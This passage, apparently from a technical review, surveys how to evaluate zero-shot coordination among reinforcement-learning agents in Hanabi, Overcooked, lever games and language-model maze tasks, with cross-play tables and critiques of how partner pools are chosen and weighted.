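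However, players can legitimately use some labels to coordinate. Treutlein and colleagues mention the economist Thomas Schelling's question of where to look for a friend you have lost in New York. People can answer it because some places are better known than others, even though the game's payoffs don't reflect this. Treutlein and colleagues set such information aside and study only coordination based on the game's structure. In one game from Hayler and colleagues, agents can coordinate on an option marked by a red arrow or on one that stands out by its payoff. Agents that wrote their strategies as code chose inconsistently between the two.

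If future partners will see the same arrow, removing it makes the test too strict. An evaluator should relabel only what those partners might label differently, such as the order of the actions or the language of the instructions.

### Repeat or switch

Some arbitrary choices remain under any relabelling. In the two-stage lever game described earlier, players choose between two levers in each of two rounds, gaining 1 point for each match and losing 1 for each miss. After a first-round match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch levers, and either strategy averages 0.5 points.

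Players without common labels can't earn more than this, because a first-round miss leaves them nothing to gain in the second round. Suppose each player then repeats its choice with probability *p*. They match if exactly one of them changes levers, so the average payoff in the second round is

2*p*(1 − *p*) − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = −(1 − 2*p*)²

This is never above 0, and it reaches 0 when *p* is ½. The players can't agree that one of them will give way, because nothing distinguishes them.

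Renaming the levers can't turn a repeating strategy into a switching one, because "the lever I pulled last time" is the same lever whatever its name. If agents from every seed learned to switch, they would score 0.5 in self-play, ordinary cross-play and the label-free game, but −0.5 with a partner that repeats.

In practice, different random seeds produced different strategies. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies with Other-Play, and the policies split 51% to 49% between the two strategies. A set of ten policies averaged −0.03 in cross-play, which is what a six-to-four split would give.

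The ambiguity depends on having only two levers. With ten levers, players who switched after a match would have nine others to choose from and would usually pick different ones, so repeating is the only optimal choice.

### Breaking ties with a random network

Treutlein and colleagues broke the tie between repeating and switching by having every party score its policies with the same random neural network and keep the policy with the highest score. They called the network a hash function, after the functions that programs use to assign a fixed number to data.

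To score a policy, the program records 2,048 games played under random symmetries. It relabels the levers in each record so that the first lever pulled becomes 0 and the next new lever becomes 1. Two players who pull lever 2 twice therefore produce the same record as two who pull lever 1 twice, while players who switch levers produce a different one. The program then feeds the records to the network and averages the outputs.

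The asymmetric lever game, a second test of the method, gives the players different roles. It has three rounds and three levers. In the first two rounds, the players gain 1 point if they match on lever 1 or lever 2 and lose 1 otherwise. In the third round, they gain 1 point if player 1 pulls lever 3, whatever player 2 does. This task makes the players distinguishable, so if they fail to match in the first round, they can rely on a rule about which of them changes levers.

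For each game, the 320 policies were divided into ten groups of 32, with each group standing for one party. The table shows the average cross-play scores over 20 different hash networks:

| Policies each party chooses from | Two-stage lever game | Asymmetric lever game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tie-breaking) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
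| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| Best possible | 0.50 | 2.00 |

More policies help because a party can only choose a strategy that at least one of its runs has produced. With two policies in the two-stage game, a quarter of the parties have no policy of the kind the network ranks higher. The chance that two parties match is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. This gives an expected score of 0.125, close to the 0.14 in the table. With eight policies, almost every party has both kinds.

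### Why the optimal solution is unsatisfactory

Tie-breaking solves the label-free problem, but the network's choice is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues thought players should repeat a choice that had just worked, but only 4 of the 20 hash networks led the parties to do so. The other 16 led all the parties to switch, and the cross-play score was equally good. If each party used its own random network and the same proportions held, two parties would agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and average only 0.18 points.

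The asymmetric game raises a further objection. To earn the full 2 points, the parties must agree on which player changes levers after a miss, but there is no good reason to pick either one. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random again. That policy averages 0 points in the first round, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third, for a total of 1.5. It can't be part of an optimal solution to the label-free problem, because arbitrarily choosing which player changes levers scores higher.

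For these reasons, they rejected the label-free problem as a definition of zero-shot coordination. A shared network can still be useful if a central authority can recommend one to everybody.

In the revised setting, the parties share an algorithm's high-level ideas but no seeds, parameters or code. Each party writes its own program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen environment. The parties could share a preference for simple strategies, but not a hash network.

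Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between a high-level idea and an implementation detail is vague, and that the revised setting has no straightforward formal definition. For example, using a strong entropy bonus seems like a high-level idea, while setting its coefficient to 0.05 seems like an implementation detail. The distinction hardly matters in Hanabi, because agents trained with different high coefficients cooperate almost perfectly. It could matter more for Off-Belief Learning, where the conventions change with the number of levels.

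### Conventions that break no symmetry

Relabelling exposes a convention only if some symmetry of the game changes that convention. In Hanabi, every recolouring turns a colour hint into another colour hint and leaves rank hints unchanged. No symmetry exchanges the two types of hint, because ranks must be played in order and colours needn't be. Agents that all signal playable cards by rank will therefore pass the test under all 120 recolourings, even though they score badly with a partner that signals by colour.

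Relabelling also doesn't reveal the effect of listing the same action twice, because renaming the two entries doesn't remove either one. The evaluator has to change the list itself to detect this effect.

Removing arbitrary conventions also doesn't give agents anything else to coordinate on, as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* points out. If several objects in a scene are equally suitable, the agents still need a way to choose the same one, and the paper proposes using what both are paying attention to.

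### Learning the symmetries

An evaluator can list Hanabi's colour symmetries by hand, but the symmetries of other games may be unknown, and computing them can be impractical. Muglich and colleagues developed a method that learns useful relabellings from play, without access to the rules. It also looks for relabellings that are not strictly symmetries.

An expected return symmetry is a relabelling of actions and observations that turns the best self-play policies into other best self-play policies. The definition considers only policies that choose actions with some randomness, favouring actions with higher expected rewards, so the relabelling must also work in situations that perfect play would never reach. Every ordinary symmetry qualifies, and so do some relabellings that change how the game unfolds.

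Muglich and colleagues give an example in which two players earn the same total whichever of two actions they match on, but the actions lead through different states. Swapping the actions is an expected return symmetry because it turns one optimal convention into the other, but it is not an ordinary symmetry because the game then unfolds differently. A test that included the swap would expose an arbitrary agreement on one of these actions, while a test based on ordinary symmetries would miss it.

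To find such relabellings in Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues trained a pool of self-play policies and froze them. They picked two actions to swap and trained a neural network to transform the observations so that the policies still scored well after the swap. They tried 64 random swaps and kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score. They then trained new agents with Other-Play, using these 11 instead of the colour symmetries. Each of the five agents in a group learned its relabellings independently.

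| Training method | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| With Other-Play, 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| With Other-Play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

Agents trained with all 120 colour symmetries averaged only 8.61 in cross-play. Much of their disagreement was therefore probably unrelated to colour names. The learned relabellings removed most of the disagreement, though Forkel and colleagues have since obtained higher cross-play scores with a strong entropy bonus.

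The results in OvercookedV2 were much weaker. In one kitchen, the learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores shrank from about 156 points to 12 mainly because the agents became much worse with their own partners.

The method also fails in the two-stage lever game with two levers, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns repeating into switching. Muglich and colleagues say that their results depend heavily on the policies used to learn the relabellings. Forkel and colleagues note that learned symmetries are approximate and that the learning method may miss some real ones. An evaluator could apply learned relabellings to trained agents as a further permutation test, but passing it would rule out only the conventions that those relabellings change.

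### Copies that differ in more than their labels

The label-free game assumes that the parties' copies are identical apart from their labels, but real simulators also differ in their details. Suppose each party in the lever game measures the payoffs with small independent errors. No two levers in a copy will then have exactly the same payoff, so Other-Play finds no symmetries and becomes ordinary self-play. Each party chooses the lever that looks best in its own copy, and the two match only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever can still be identified as the worst, but the algorithm no longer selects it.

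*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of problem, in which each agent sees its own inaccurate version of the game and must then cooperate in the true one. The parties know what kinds of games are possible and how the errors arise, but not which version the other has seen. They might be firms whose rescue robots have different sensors.

Anwar and colleagues show that when each agent has an inaccurate version of the game, the problem can be treated as a standard coordination problem in a larger game. The true version is part of the larger game's hidden state, and each agent privately observes its own inaccurate version. Existing methods such as Other-Play can then train agents on many versions of the game.

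One test is a lever game with three levers and 16 rounds. The true payoffs vary from game to game, each agent sees them with errors, and the agents lose 2 points when they choose different levers. Agents trained with a fixed level of error cooperated well with partners that had the same level. When the levels differed, the pair did only as well as if both agents had the less accurate information.

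Varying the error levels during training largely solved this problem. An agent that saw the exact payoffs could then lead a badly informed partner, and the pair did about as well as two fully informed agents. This worked only over repeated rounds, because players who choose just once cannot learn from each other.

When Anwar and colleagues paired an agent that had the varied training with one trained at a fixed error level, the pair did little better than two agents trained at fixed levels. A party therefore gains little from preparing for differences between simulators unless its partner does the same.

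## Pairing with agents trained by other algorithms

Tests that use relabelled games or noisy simulators still pair agents trained by the same algorithm, so they can miss a convention that the algorithm itself pushes every run towards. An evaluator can check for such a convention by pairing the agents with partners trained by a different algorithm.

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, gave this test a formal definition. The inter-algorithm cross-play score of algorithm A is the average score of its agents when they play with agents from the other algorithms in a chosen pool. If those algorithms are B₁, B₂ and so on, the score is

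Inter(A) = w₁ × XP(A, B₁) + w₂ × XP(A, B₂) + …

where XP(A, B₁) is the average score of an agent from A with an agent from B₁. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the algorithms' shares of the pool, and they add up to 1.

Lucas and Allen were concerned that a pool full of methods designed to play with strangers would favour other methods of that kind, so they added a one-sided score that uses only partners trained by algorithms not designed for that purpose.

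A 2018 Hanabi competition used this idea before it was defined. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes the competition's two tracks. In the Mirror track, copies of one agent played together. In the Mixed track, each agent played with a random set of unknown agents. According to Lucas and Allen, the winning scores in the 2018 and 2019 competitions were 20.6 in the Mirror track and 13.2 in the Mixed track.

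### Nine algorithms in one pool

Lucas and Allen collected 104 Hanabi agents from earlier research and trained 24 of their own. Every pair of these 128 agents played 2,500 two-player games, about 41 million in total.

The agents came from nine algorithms. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns the value of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add up the agents' separate estimates to predict the team's reward. SAD builds on VDN, and six of the nine algorithms are SAD or variants of it. Some variants add Other-Play, the card-prediction task (a combination often written SAD+AUX), or Any-Play, which is Lucas and Allen's method.

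| Algorithm | Self-play | Same algorithm, different runs | Inter-algorithm | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
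| SAD with Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD with card prediction and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

IQL, VDN and SAD supply the partners for the one-sided test, so they have no one-sided score.

Off-Belief Learning ranked first when agents played with others trained by the same algorithm and last in the other two tests. Its runs all converge on nearly the same policy, but Lucas and Allen point out that nothing ensures that this policy works with others, and that other algorithms are unlikely to arrive at it.

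SAD with card prediction and Any-Play had the highest score in both tests with other algorithms. Most of its advantage over plain SAD comes from card prediction, which raises the inter-algorithm score from 7.3 to 13.1, while Any-Play adds another 1.1 points. Any-Play without card prediction ranks sixth of nine. Even the best one-sided score, 7.4, is less than a third of the maximum.

Lucas and Allen also calculated how closely the four scores are correlated across algorithms, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 means no linear relationship:

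| | Same algorithm, different runs | Inter-algorithm | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 0.055 | −0.23 | −0.55 |
| **Same algorithm, different runs** | | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| **Inter-algorithm** | | | 0.89 |

Ordinary cross-play scores predicted inter-algorithm scores very well for eight of the nine algorithms, with a correlation of about 0.95. With so few algorithms, adding Off-Belief Learning is enough to lower the correlation to 0.24. It scored highest in ordinary cross-play, but much lower with other algorithms than that result would predict.

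The one-sided correlations are even less certain because they are calculated from only six algorithms. Lucas and Allen also report a correlation of −0.08 between one-sided and ordinary cross-play scores, but the six rows in the first table that have one-sided scores give about −0.59.

### How Any-Play trains an agent

Any-Play gives the two players different jobs during training. At the start of each game, one player, the specialiser, receives a random number *z* between 1 and N and learns a different style of play for each number. The other player, the accommodator, doesn't see the number and has to work it out from the specialiser's moves. Both receive the reward

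R = game reward + λ log q(*z*)

where q(*z*) is the probability that the accommodator assigns to the correct number, and λ here sets the importance of guessing it. The logarithm is zero when the accommodator is certain of the right number and negative otherwise, so the specialiser benefits from making its styles easy to tell apart. It must still play well, because the game reward counts too. After training, only the accommodator is used. It has practised with many styles, so it should cope better with a stranger's.

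In Hanabi, Lucas and Allen used 16 or 64 styles, depending on the network. They also tested the method on the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice can send one of two signals, remove the barrier, or end the game. With four styles, all ten independently trained pairs were compatible and matched the best result of Off-Belief Learning. With two, three, five or six styles, some pairs failed.

Four styles worked because Alice has exactly four actions. She used her action to reveal *z*, so it carried no information about the pet, and Bob learned to guess only when he could see the animal. With fewer styles, Alice had spare actions for a private code about the pet. With more, a single action couldn't identify every style, and the pairs found different compromises. The method therefore discouraged private codes in this game only when the number of styles matched the number of Alice's actions.

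### The pool decides the result

Suppose an evaluator has two types of partner, X and Y. Agent A scores 20 with type X and 4 with type Y, while agent B scores 13 with both.

| Pool | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Three of type X for each of type Y | 16 | 13 |
| One of type X for each of type Y | 12 | 13 |
| One of type X for each three of type Y | 8 | 13 |

Agent A wins if more than 9/16 of the partners (about 56%) are of type X. Neither agent has changed, so the ranking depends only on how many partners of each type the evaluator happened to collect.

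Lucas and Allen warn that inter-algorithm scores from different pools can't be compared, and that a pool can favour one class of algorithm. Of the 104 agents in their own pool, 92 were built on VDN (74 of which also used SAD), and only five came from Off-Belief Learning. They argue that this imbalance did not help Any-Play, because plain SAD did worse than IQL and VDN even though most of the agents in the pool used SAD.

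That argument is reasonable for SAD but doesn't cover card prediction, which many of the partners shared with the winning method. If every partner counts equally, the published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of partners affected the winning method's score. It averaged 14.2 across all 116 partners and 7.4 with the 50 from the one-sided pool, so it must have averaged about 19 with the other 66. More than half of those 66 had learned card prediction too. Its overall score would have been below 9 if 90% of the partners had come from the one-sided pool, and about 18 if only 10% had.

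Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, examined why some partners are much easier to play with than others. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms (IQL, VDN and SAD) and had all 900 ordered combinations play 10,000 games. For each combination, they recorded how often the new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner. The more often the two agreed, the higher the score, with correlations between 0.874 and 0.905 for the three algorithms.

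An agent can therefore do well in an inter-algorithm test because some partners in the pool resemble its training partner. Different algorithms often share a network design, a way of presenting the cards or an extra training task, and any of these could lead them to the same arbitrary convention. Agents trained by different algorithms could then score well together only because they share that convention, as agents trained from different seeds can.

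Scores labeled "inter-algorithm" can also come from a narrow pool of partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports inter-algorithm scores in Overcooked, but all ten of its test partners learned with VDN. Each partner received its own random extra rewards during training, which made their strategies differ but would not remove any bias that VDN gives to all its agents.

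### Choosing and weighting partners

Dizdarević and colleagues call the selection of test partners a central issue in evaluating ad hoc coordination. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, propose two requirements for a Hanabi pool. Each partner should be able to score highly with at least some other agent. The partners should also differ from one another, which Nekoei and colleagues measure as

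D = 1 − (average cross-play score among the partners) / 25

D is 0 if all the partners score 25 with each other and 1 if they all score 0. A high D means the partners aren't near-copies of each other, but they may still be unlike the partners an agent will meet later.

The evaluator then has to choose the weights. Counting every agent equally gives the most influence to the algorithm with the most agents. In Lucas and Allen's pool, plain SAD had 25 agents and Off-Belief Learning had five. Averaging within each algorithm and then across algorithms removes that imbalance, but it still counts SAD six times because its variants are treated as separate algorithms.

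A third option is to group partners by behaviour and give each group equal weight. The Overcooked study of theory of mind has a suitable measure of similarity, although it uses it to sort training partners. For two pairs of agents, A and B, it divides their cross-play scores by their self-play scores:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

A value of 1 means the agents play together as well as they do with their own partners. In one kitchen, a clustering program used these values to divide ten pairs into three groups.

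Every way of weighting the partners favours some agents over others, so the evaluator should publish the full matrix of scores, with a row for each tested agent and a column for each partner. Readers can then apply weights that fit the partners they expect.

### Is it fair to blame the agent?

Researchers who work on zero-shot coordination can object that their methods assume an agreed algorithm, an assumption that, as Wolski and colleagues note, sidesteps inter-algorithm cross-play. The partners in the one-sided test were not trained with that algorithm, and they rely on arbitrary conventions of their own. SAD agents average only 4.5 points with SAD agents from other runs, so a newcomer's failure to coordinate with them is hardly a serious fault. Nekoei and colleagues also consider it unreasonable, at least in Hanabi, to expect one algorithm to perform well with every expert partner.

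In the lever game, for example, the one-sided test would rank an agent that guesses above one that pulls the 0.9 lever, which is the right choice for zero-shot coordination.

But partners in actual use won't have run the agreed algorithm either. Arbitrary partners also only partly explain Off-Belief Learning's low score. These partners were difficult to cooperate with, but the other methods averaged between 5.6 and 7.4 with them, while Off-Belief Learning averaged 1.0.

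How well Off-Belief Learning does with unfamiliar partners depends on the partners. It did much better than Other-Play with Color Bot and Clone Bot, but much worse than Other-Play with Lucas and Allen's partners. A score of 7 out of 25 is also hard to interpret without knowing the best possible score with the same partners. An evaluator can roughly estimate that score by training an agent directly on half of the pool and testing it on the other half.

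### Forty partners in 2025

Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, repeated the one-sided test in two-player Hanabi with 40 partners trained by IQL, VDN, SAD and SAD with card prediction. They trained five seeds of each method:

| Method | Inter-seed cross-play | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
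| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| Trajectory Diversity | 15.95 | 14.13 |
| Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| Scalable Population Training | 20.77 | 15.95 |

The last three methods train a varied population of partners and an agent that learns to cooperate with all of them. Scalable Population Training, Hui and colleagues' own method, fits the whole population into one network. The members share most of the network, and each has a small separate part that chooses its actions. A further training term pushes the members to act differently in the same situation.

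Off-Belief Learning again fell from first place on the inter-seed test to last. The other five methods have the same order in both columns, but the three population methods are too close to rank because their one-sided scores have standard errors of about 3 points.

These scores are much higher than Lucas and Allen's, but the two papers classify SAD with card prediction differently. Hui and colleagues counted it among the algorithms not designed for playing with strangers, while Lucas and Allen counted it among those that were. Reclassifying this one algorithm changes the whole scale, so the higher scores don't mean the field improved that much in three years. Scores also depend on which individual partners are chosen, because Hui and colleagues found that some were easy and others hard for nearly every agent. They consider neither kind of cross-play sufficient and report both.

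The high-entropy agents that Forkel and colleagues trained score about as well between seeds as Off-Belief Learning does, but a literature search found no published test of how they score with other algorithms' agents. They could do well or badly. Off-Belief Learning agents agree between seeds but fail almost completely with other algorithms' agents, while SAD with card prediction and Other-Play scored 22.1 when paired with agents trained the same way and still tied for second across algorithms. Nekoei and colleagues have released their trained agents, which could serve as partners in such a test.

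### Training in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) designed the evaluation in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* with shared conventions in mind. They point out that agents trained with different seeds in a single Overcooked kitchen might all happen to learn the same strategy, such as always walking clockwise.

Their training method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, uses ordinary self-play but constantly changes the kitchen, so an agent gains little from a habit that works in only one layout. A program can generate up to about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts, and it withholds the five standard kitchens for testing. Jha and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two self-play agents trained in one of the standard kitchens. One had learned to walk clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and they struggled to work together, but an agent trained across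 many kitchens cooperated with each of them.

Jha and colleagues trained six seeds for each method and paired their agents with agents trained by ordinary self-play and by two methods designed for unfamiliar partners. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, their agents did about as well with other algorithms' agents as population-trained agents did. This is a good result for agents that had never seen those kitchens, and a shared walking direction is unlikely to explain their high cross-play scores given this result.

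They also avoided fixing the weights in advance by treating the table of scores as the payoffs of a larger game in which each player chooses a training algorithm. An algorithm that scores above average becomes more common, which changes the mix of partners for everyone, and the process repeats. The mix moved towards Cross-Environment Cooperation or a version of it with extra training in the test kitchen.

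This calculation isn't fully neutral, because as an algorithm spreads, its agents meet each other more often and the score between its own seeds counts for more. Suppose two algorithms each score 20 with their own kind and 4 with the other. Whichever starts with more than half the population will take over, even if its success depends on an arbitrary convention. The scores with other algorithms' agents are therefore better evidence than the final population mix.

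### Learning a partner's habits

An agent that doesn't know its partner's conventions at first may be able to learn them. *The 2018 Hanabi competition* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, 2019) describes a track that the organisers added for this in 2019, in which agents could collect statistics over several games.

Nekoei and colleagues tested how quickly trained Hanabi agents adapt to a new partner. The partner's policy stays fixed while the agent continues training with it. They measure the total shortfall over T games, which they call adaptation regret:

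Regret = T × C − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T)

C is the best possible score with that partner, set to 25, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the scores in successive games. A low regret can come from a good start or from fast learning. Suppose one agent scores 15 in every game, while another scores 5 in each of the first 500 games and 24 in each game after that. After 1,000 games, their regrets are 10,000 and 10,500, so they look about equally good. After 2,000 games, the regrets are 20,000 and 11,500. The evaluator therefore needs to report the scores over time as well as the total regret.

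All the methods needed on the order of millions of interactions to learn to play well with partners trained by other algorithms, and thousands of games even with carefully tuned settings. With the most varied partners, Off-Belief Learning began at about the same score as IQL, was behind after 20,000 games and moved ahead only after about 200,000. One of those partners was an Off-Belief Learning agent, which probably helped it. Adding Other-Play to IQL or VDN made adaptation worse.

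These agents adapted to a partner by retraining their networks, which is slow. The theory-of-mind method in Overcooked adapts within a single game by choosing among policies it has already learned. It trains one specialist for each group of similar partners, then selects the specialist for the group that a new partner's moves most resemble. In six of the seven layouts where both cooks could see the whole kitchen, it did at least as well as a single agent trained with all the partners. However, its test partners were produced by the same kind of training as its practice partners, so it was likely to have a suitable specialist.

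### Mixed pairs of language models

Agents built on language models can discuss a convention before relying on it. Davidson and colleagues tested this with a maze in which each model sees about half of the cells and both must agree on every move. A pair scores 1 for reaching the goal and a fraction of that for partial progress. They paired models with copies of themselves, and also paired different models for at least 50 mazes per combination.

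The score depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Averaging the two orders into one cross-play score would give about 0.70 and hide the difference. Two weak models from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

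Some of the failures were conflicts between conventions. In one conversation, a model gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. Neither model noticed at first because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which mean the same thing either way. Both players were copies of Grok 3, so even two copies of the same model may not share a convention.

Mixed pairs disagreed more often than pairs of copies, but about the same kinds of things. Much of o3's advantage came from its opening message, which explained how to number the cells, where the start was and what information o3 needed. When Davidson and colleagues let o3 write only that message and then replaced o3 with a copy of its weaker partner, the two weaker models did substantially better than they had without the message.

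## Pairing with partners of known conventions and with models of human players

Pools like Lucas and Allen's contain whatever agents earlier researchers happened to release. An evaluator can instead choose partners whose conventions are known, or who play like the people the agent will eventually meet, which makes the scores easier to interpret. If an agent fails with a partner that signals by colour, for example, the evaluator knows which convention it failed to understand.

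### Replacing one member of a working team

Stone and colleagues described a procedure for this in their 2010 challenge. It compares two candidates as teammates for a chosen pool of agents on a chosen set of tasks:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team of at least two agents from the pool whose expected score on that task reaches a set minimum.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second candidate.
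5. Repeat many times and add up each candidate's scores.

The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and those tasks. The candidates may know the pool in advance, but not which team they will join.

The minimum score in step 2 excludes partners that can't play well with anyone, but partners with strange conventions can still pass, because a SAD agent and its training partner play very well together. Both candidates fill the same vacancy, so a difficult task or an awkward team affects them equally.

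Stone and colleagues let the evaluator choose the pool, so the shared-convention problem can recur. If every team in a Hanabi pool signals playable cards by rank, a candidate that does the same will win. For example, Other-Play does better than level 4 Off-Belief Learning when paired with Rank Bot, but far worse when paired with Color Bot.

In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) used the procedure with agents that collect food or hunt prey on a grid. They first ran each original team to get a result for the replacement to match. Each team followed one of three written strategies, such as always heading for the nearest target. The replacement had practised with all of these teams and only had to recognise which one it had joined. A good result shows that an agent can identify familiar conventions, but not that it can cope with new ones.

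The Hanabi benchmark by Bard and colleagues includes challenges for self-play and for cooperation with an ad hoc team. In their ad hoc experiments, the partners came from separate runs of two learning algorithms, so nobody had chosen their conventions. To compare agents with human skill, the researchers used hand-written bots with human-style conventions instead of online game records, which they distrusted because players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. Such bots can also serve as test partners, since anyone can read the rules they follow.

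### Partners that cover a game's conventions

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, built partners for three games whose conventions they could list beforehand:

- **Repeated matrix game:** two players choose among eight actions 20 times and score when they match.
- **Point Mass Rendezvous:** two players must meet at one of six landmarks.
- **Task-Relay:** two players build an object by one of five routes, such as welding or riveting. Only the player holding the object can work on it. Changing tools takes time, so the other player should be preparing the next tool.

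Each game has a version in which all conventions earn the same reward, one in which some earn more than others, and one in which each earns a different reward.

The candidates are paired with three sets of partners. Fixed partners follow one convention each and together cover every convention. Trained adaptive partners have practised with only some of the fixed partners, so they can follow several conventions but not all. Hand-written adaptive partners can also follow only some conventions. In the matrix game, for example, one repeats a default action until the candidate plays a second action that it is programmed to copy, then plays that action for the rest of the game.

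The ConventionPlay agent trains with both fixed and adaptive partners. Sriraman and colleagues compared it with several earlier methods. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a group of self-play agents and with less skilled versions of them saved earlier in training. A five-level form of k-level reasoning trains each level with all the levels below it. The other methods train deliberately varied populations.

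The table gives average scores over five seeds when every convention has a different value. The highest possible score is 100. ConventionPlay has two versions, and these results are for the one that groups its training partners by spectral clustering, a standard way of finding similar rows in a matrix.

| Game | Partners | Fictitious Co-Play | K-level reasoning | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
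| Matrix game | Fixed | 37.4 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| | Trained adaptive | 24.0 | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| | Hand-written adaptive | 14.9 | 15.4 | 17.2 |
| Rendezvous | Fixed | 56.5 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| | Trained adaptive | 53.7 | 53.1 | 66.1 |
| | Hand-written adaptive | 27.9 | 27.5 | 36.6 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 38.9 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| | Trained adaptive | 14.5 | 3.3 | 53.7 |
| | Hand-written adaptive | 24.8 | 10.1 | 58.6 |

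The three methods perform similarly with fixed partners, but ConventionPlay does better with adaptive ones, often by a wide margin. The other two have learned to follow whatever their partner seems to be doing, so the pair can settle on a poor convention even when both could use a better one. ConventionPlay tries a better convention first. In the matrix game, with a partner fixed on the least valuable action, it kept trying for three to six turns before following the partner, while most of the other methods followed within three.

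Two of the population methods came closer to ConventionPlay with trained adaptive partners in the matrix game, scoring 48.1 and 46.3, but they did much worse with fixed partners. ConventionPlay tests its partner, which can lower its performance. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss at no more than 5% with fixed partners, but in the version of Task-Relay where only some conventions give higher rewards, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 and the best alternative 81.3.

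Adaptive partners can expose a failure even when all conventions give the same reward. In that version of Task-Relay, the k-level agent scored 87.6 with fixed partners but only 8.6 with trained adaptive ones. The score fell because each player kept waiting for the other to commit. Agents from ordinary self-play usually behave like fixed partners, so an evaluator who tested only with them would probably miss this failure.

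### Measuring against the best possible score

Many of the scores in the table look low because the partners can't follow the most valuable convention. Sriraman and colleagues therefore also report coordination efficiency, which for a candidate π and a partner π′ is

η(π, π′) = J(π, π′) / J*(π′)

where J*(π′) is the best score that anyone could achieve with that partner. Inter-algorithm tests usually lack this figure, but here the evaluator can work it out because each partner's conventions are known.

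Comparing agents by efficiency instead of score can change the result. With fixed partners in the matrix game, Fictitious Co-Play and ConventionPlay differ by less than one point in score, but their efficiencies are 95% and 86% respectively. ConventionPlay loses points mostly with partners that use low-value conventions. Those points barely affect the average score, but they are a large share of what such a partner could have earned.

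### Conventions that seeds rarely find

In another experiment, Sriraman and colleagues showed why it can be a mistake to take test partners from independent seeds. They used a matrix game with ten actions, grouped into four equally valuable conventions of one, one, two and six actions. Players score if their actions belong to the same convention.

Two players who choose at random match 42 times in 100, and 36 of those matches are in the largest convention. Learning agents therefore encounter that convention far more often than the others, and most of the self-play seeds settled on it. An agent trained with these seeds did poorly when its test partners used all four conventions equally often. Giving each convention equal weight in training raised its score by up to 40%. An evaluator who draws test partners from independent seeds will get the same imbalance, and may have to build partners with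 rare conventions by hand.

This approach works for games with five or eight conventions, but nobody can list all the conventions possible in Hanabi. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues defined shared conventions without a list. Two policies share a convention if their cross-play score is at most a small amount ε below the lower of their self-play scores. They follow different conventions if it is at least δ below, where δ is larger than ε. However, some pairs may fall between the two thresholds. Agent A may also cooperate with B, and B with C, while A and C fail together.

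### Choosing partners by the response they need

*ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit that Xihuai Wang and colleagues released in 2024, provides a way to choose test partners for games without a list of known conventions. The evaluator trains many possible partners, each with its own extra rewards for certain events in the game, such as picking up a plate in Overcooked. For each partner, the evaluator then trains a best response, an agent that learns to score as highly as possible with that partner. The toolkit selects the set of partners whose best responses differ most from one another.

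Comparing the responses is useful because partners can behave differently and still need the same help. One cook may fetch onions from the left and another from the right, but both may need someone to deliver the soup. Including both cooks would add little to the test.

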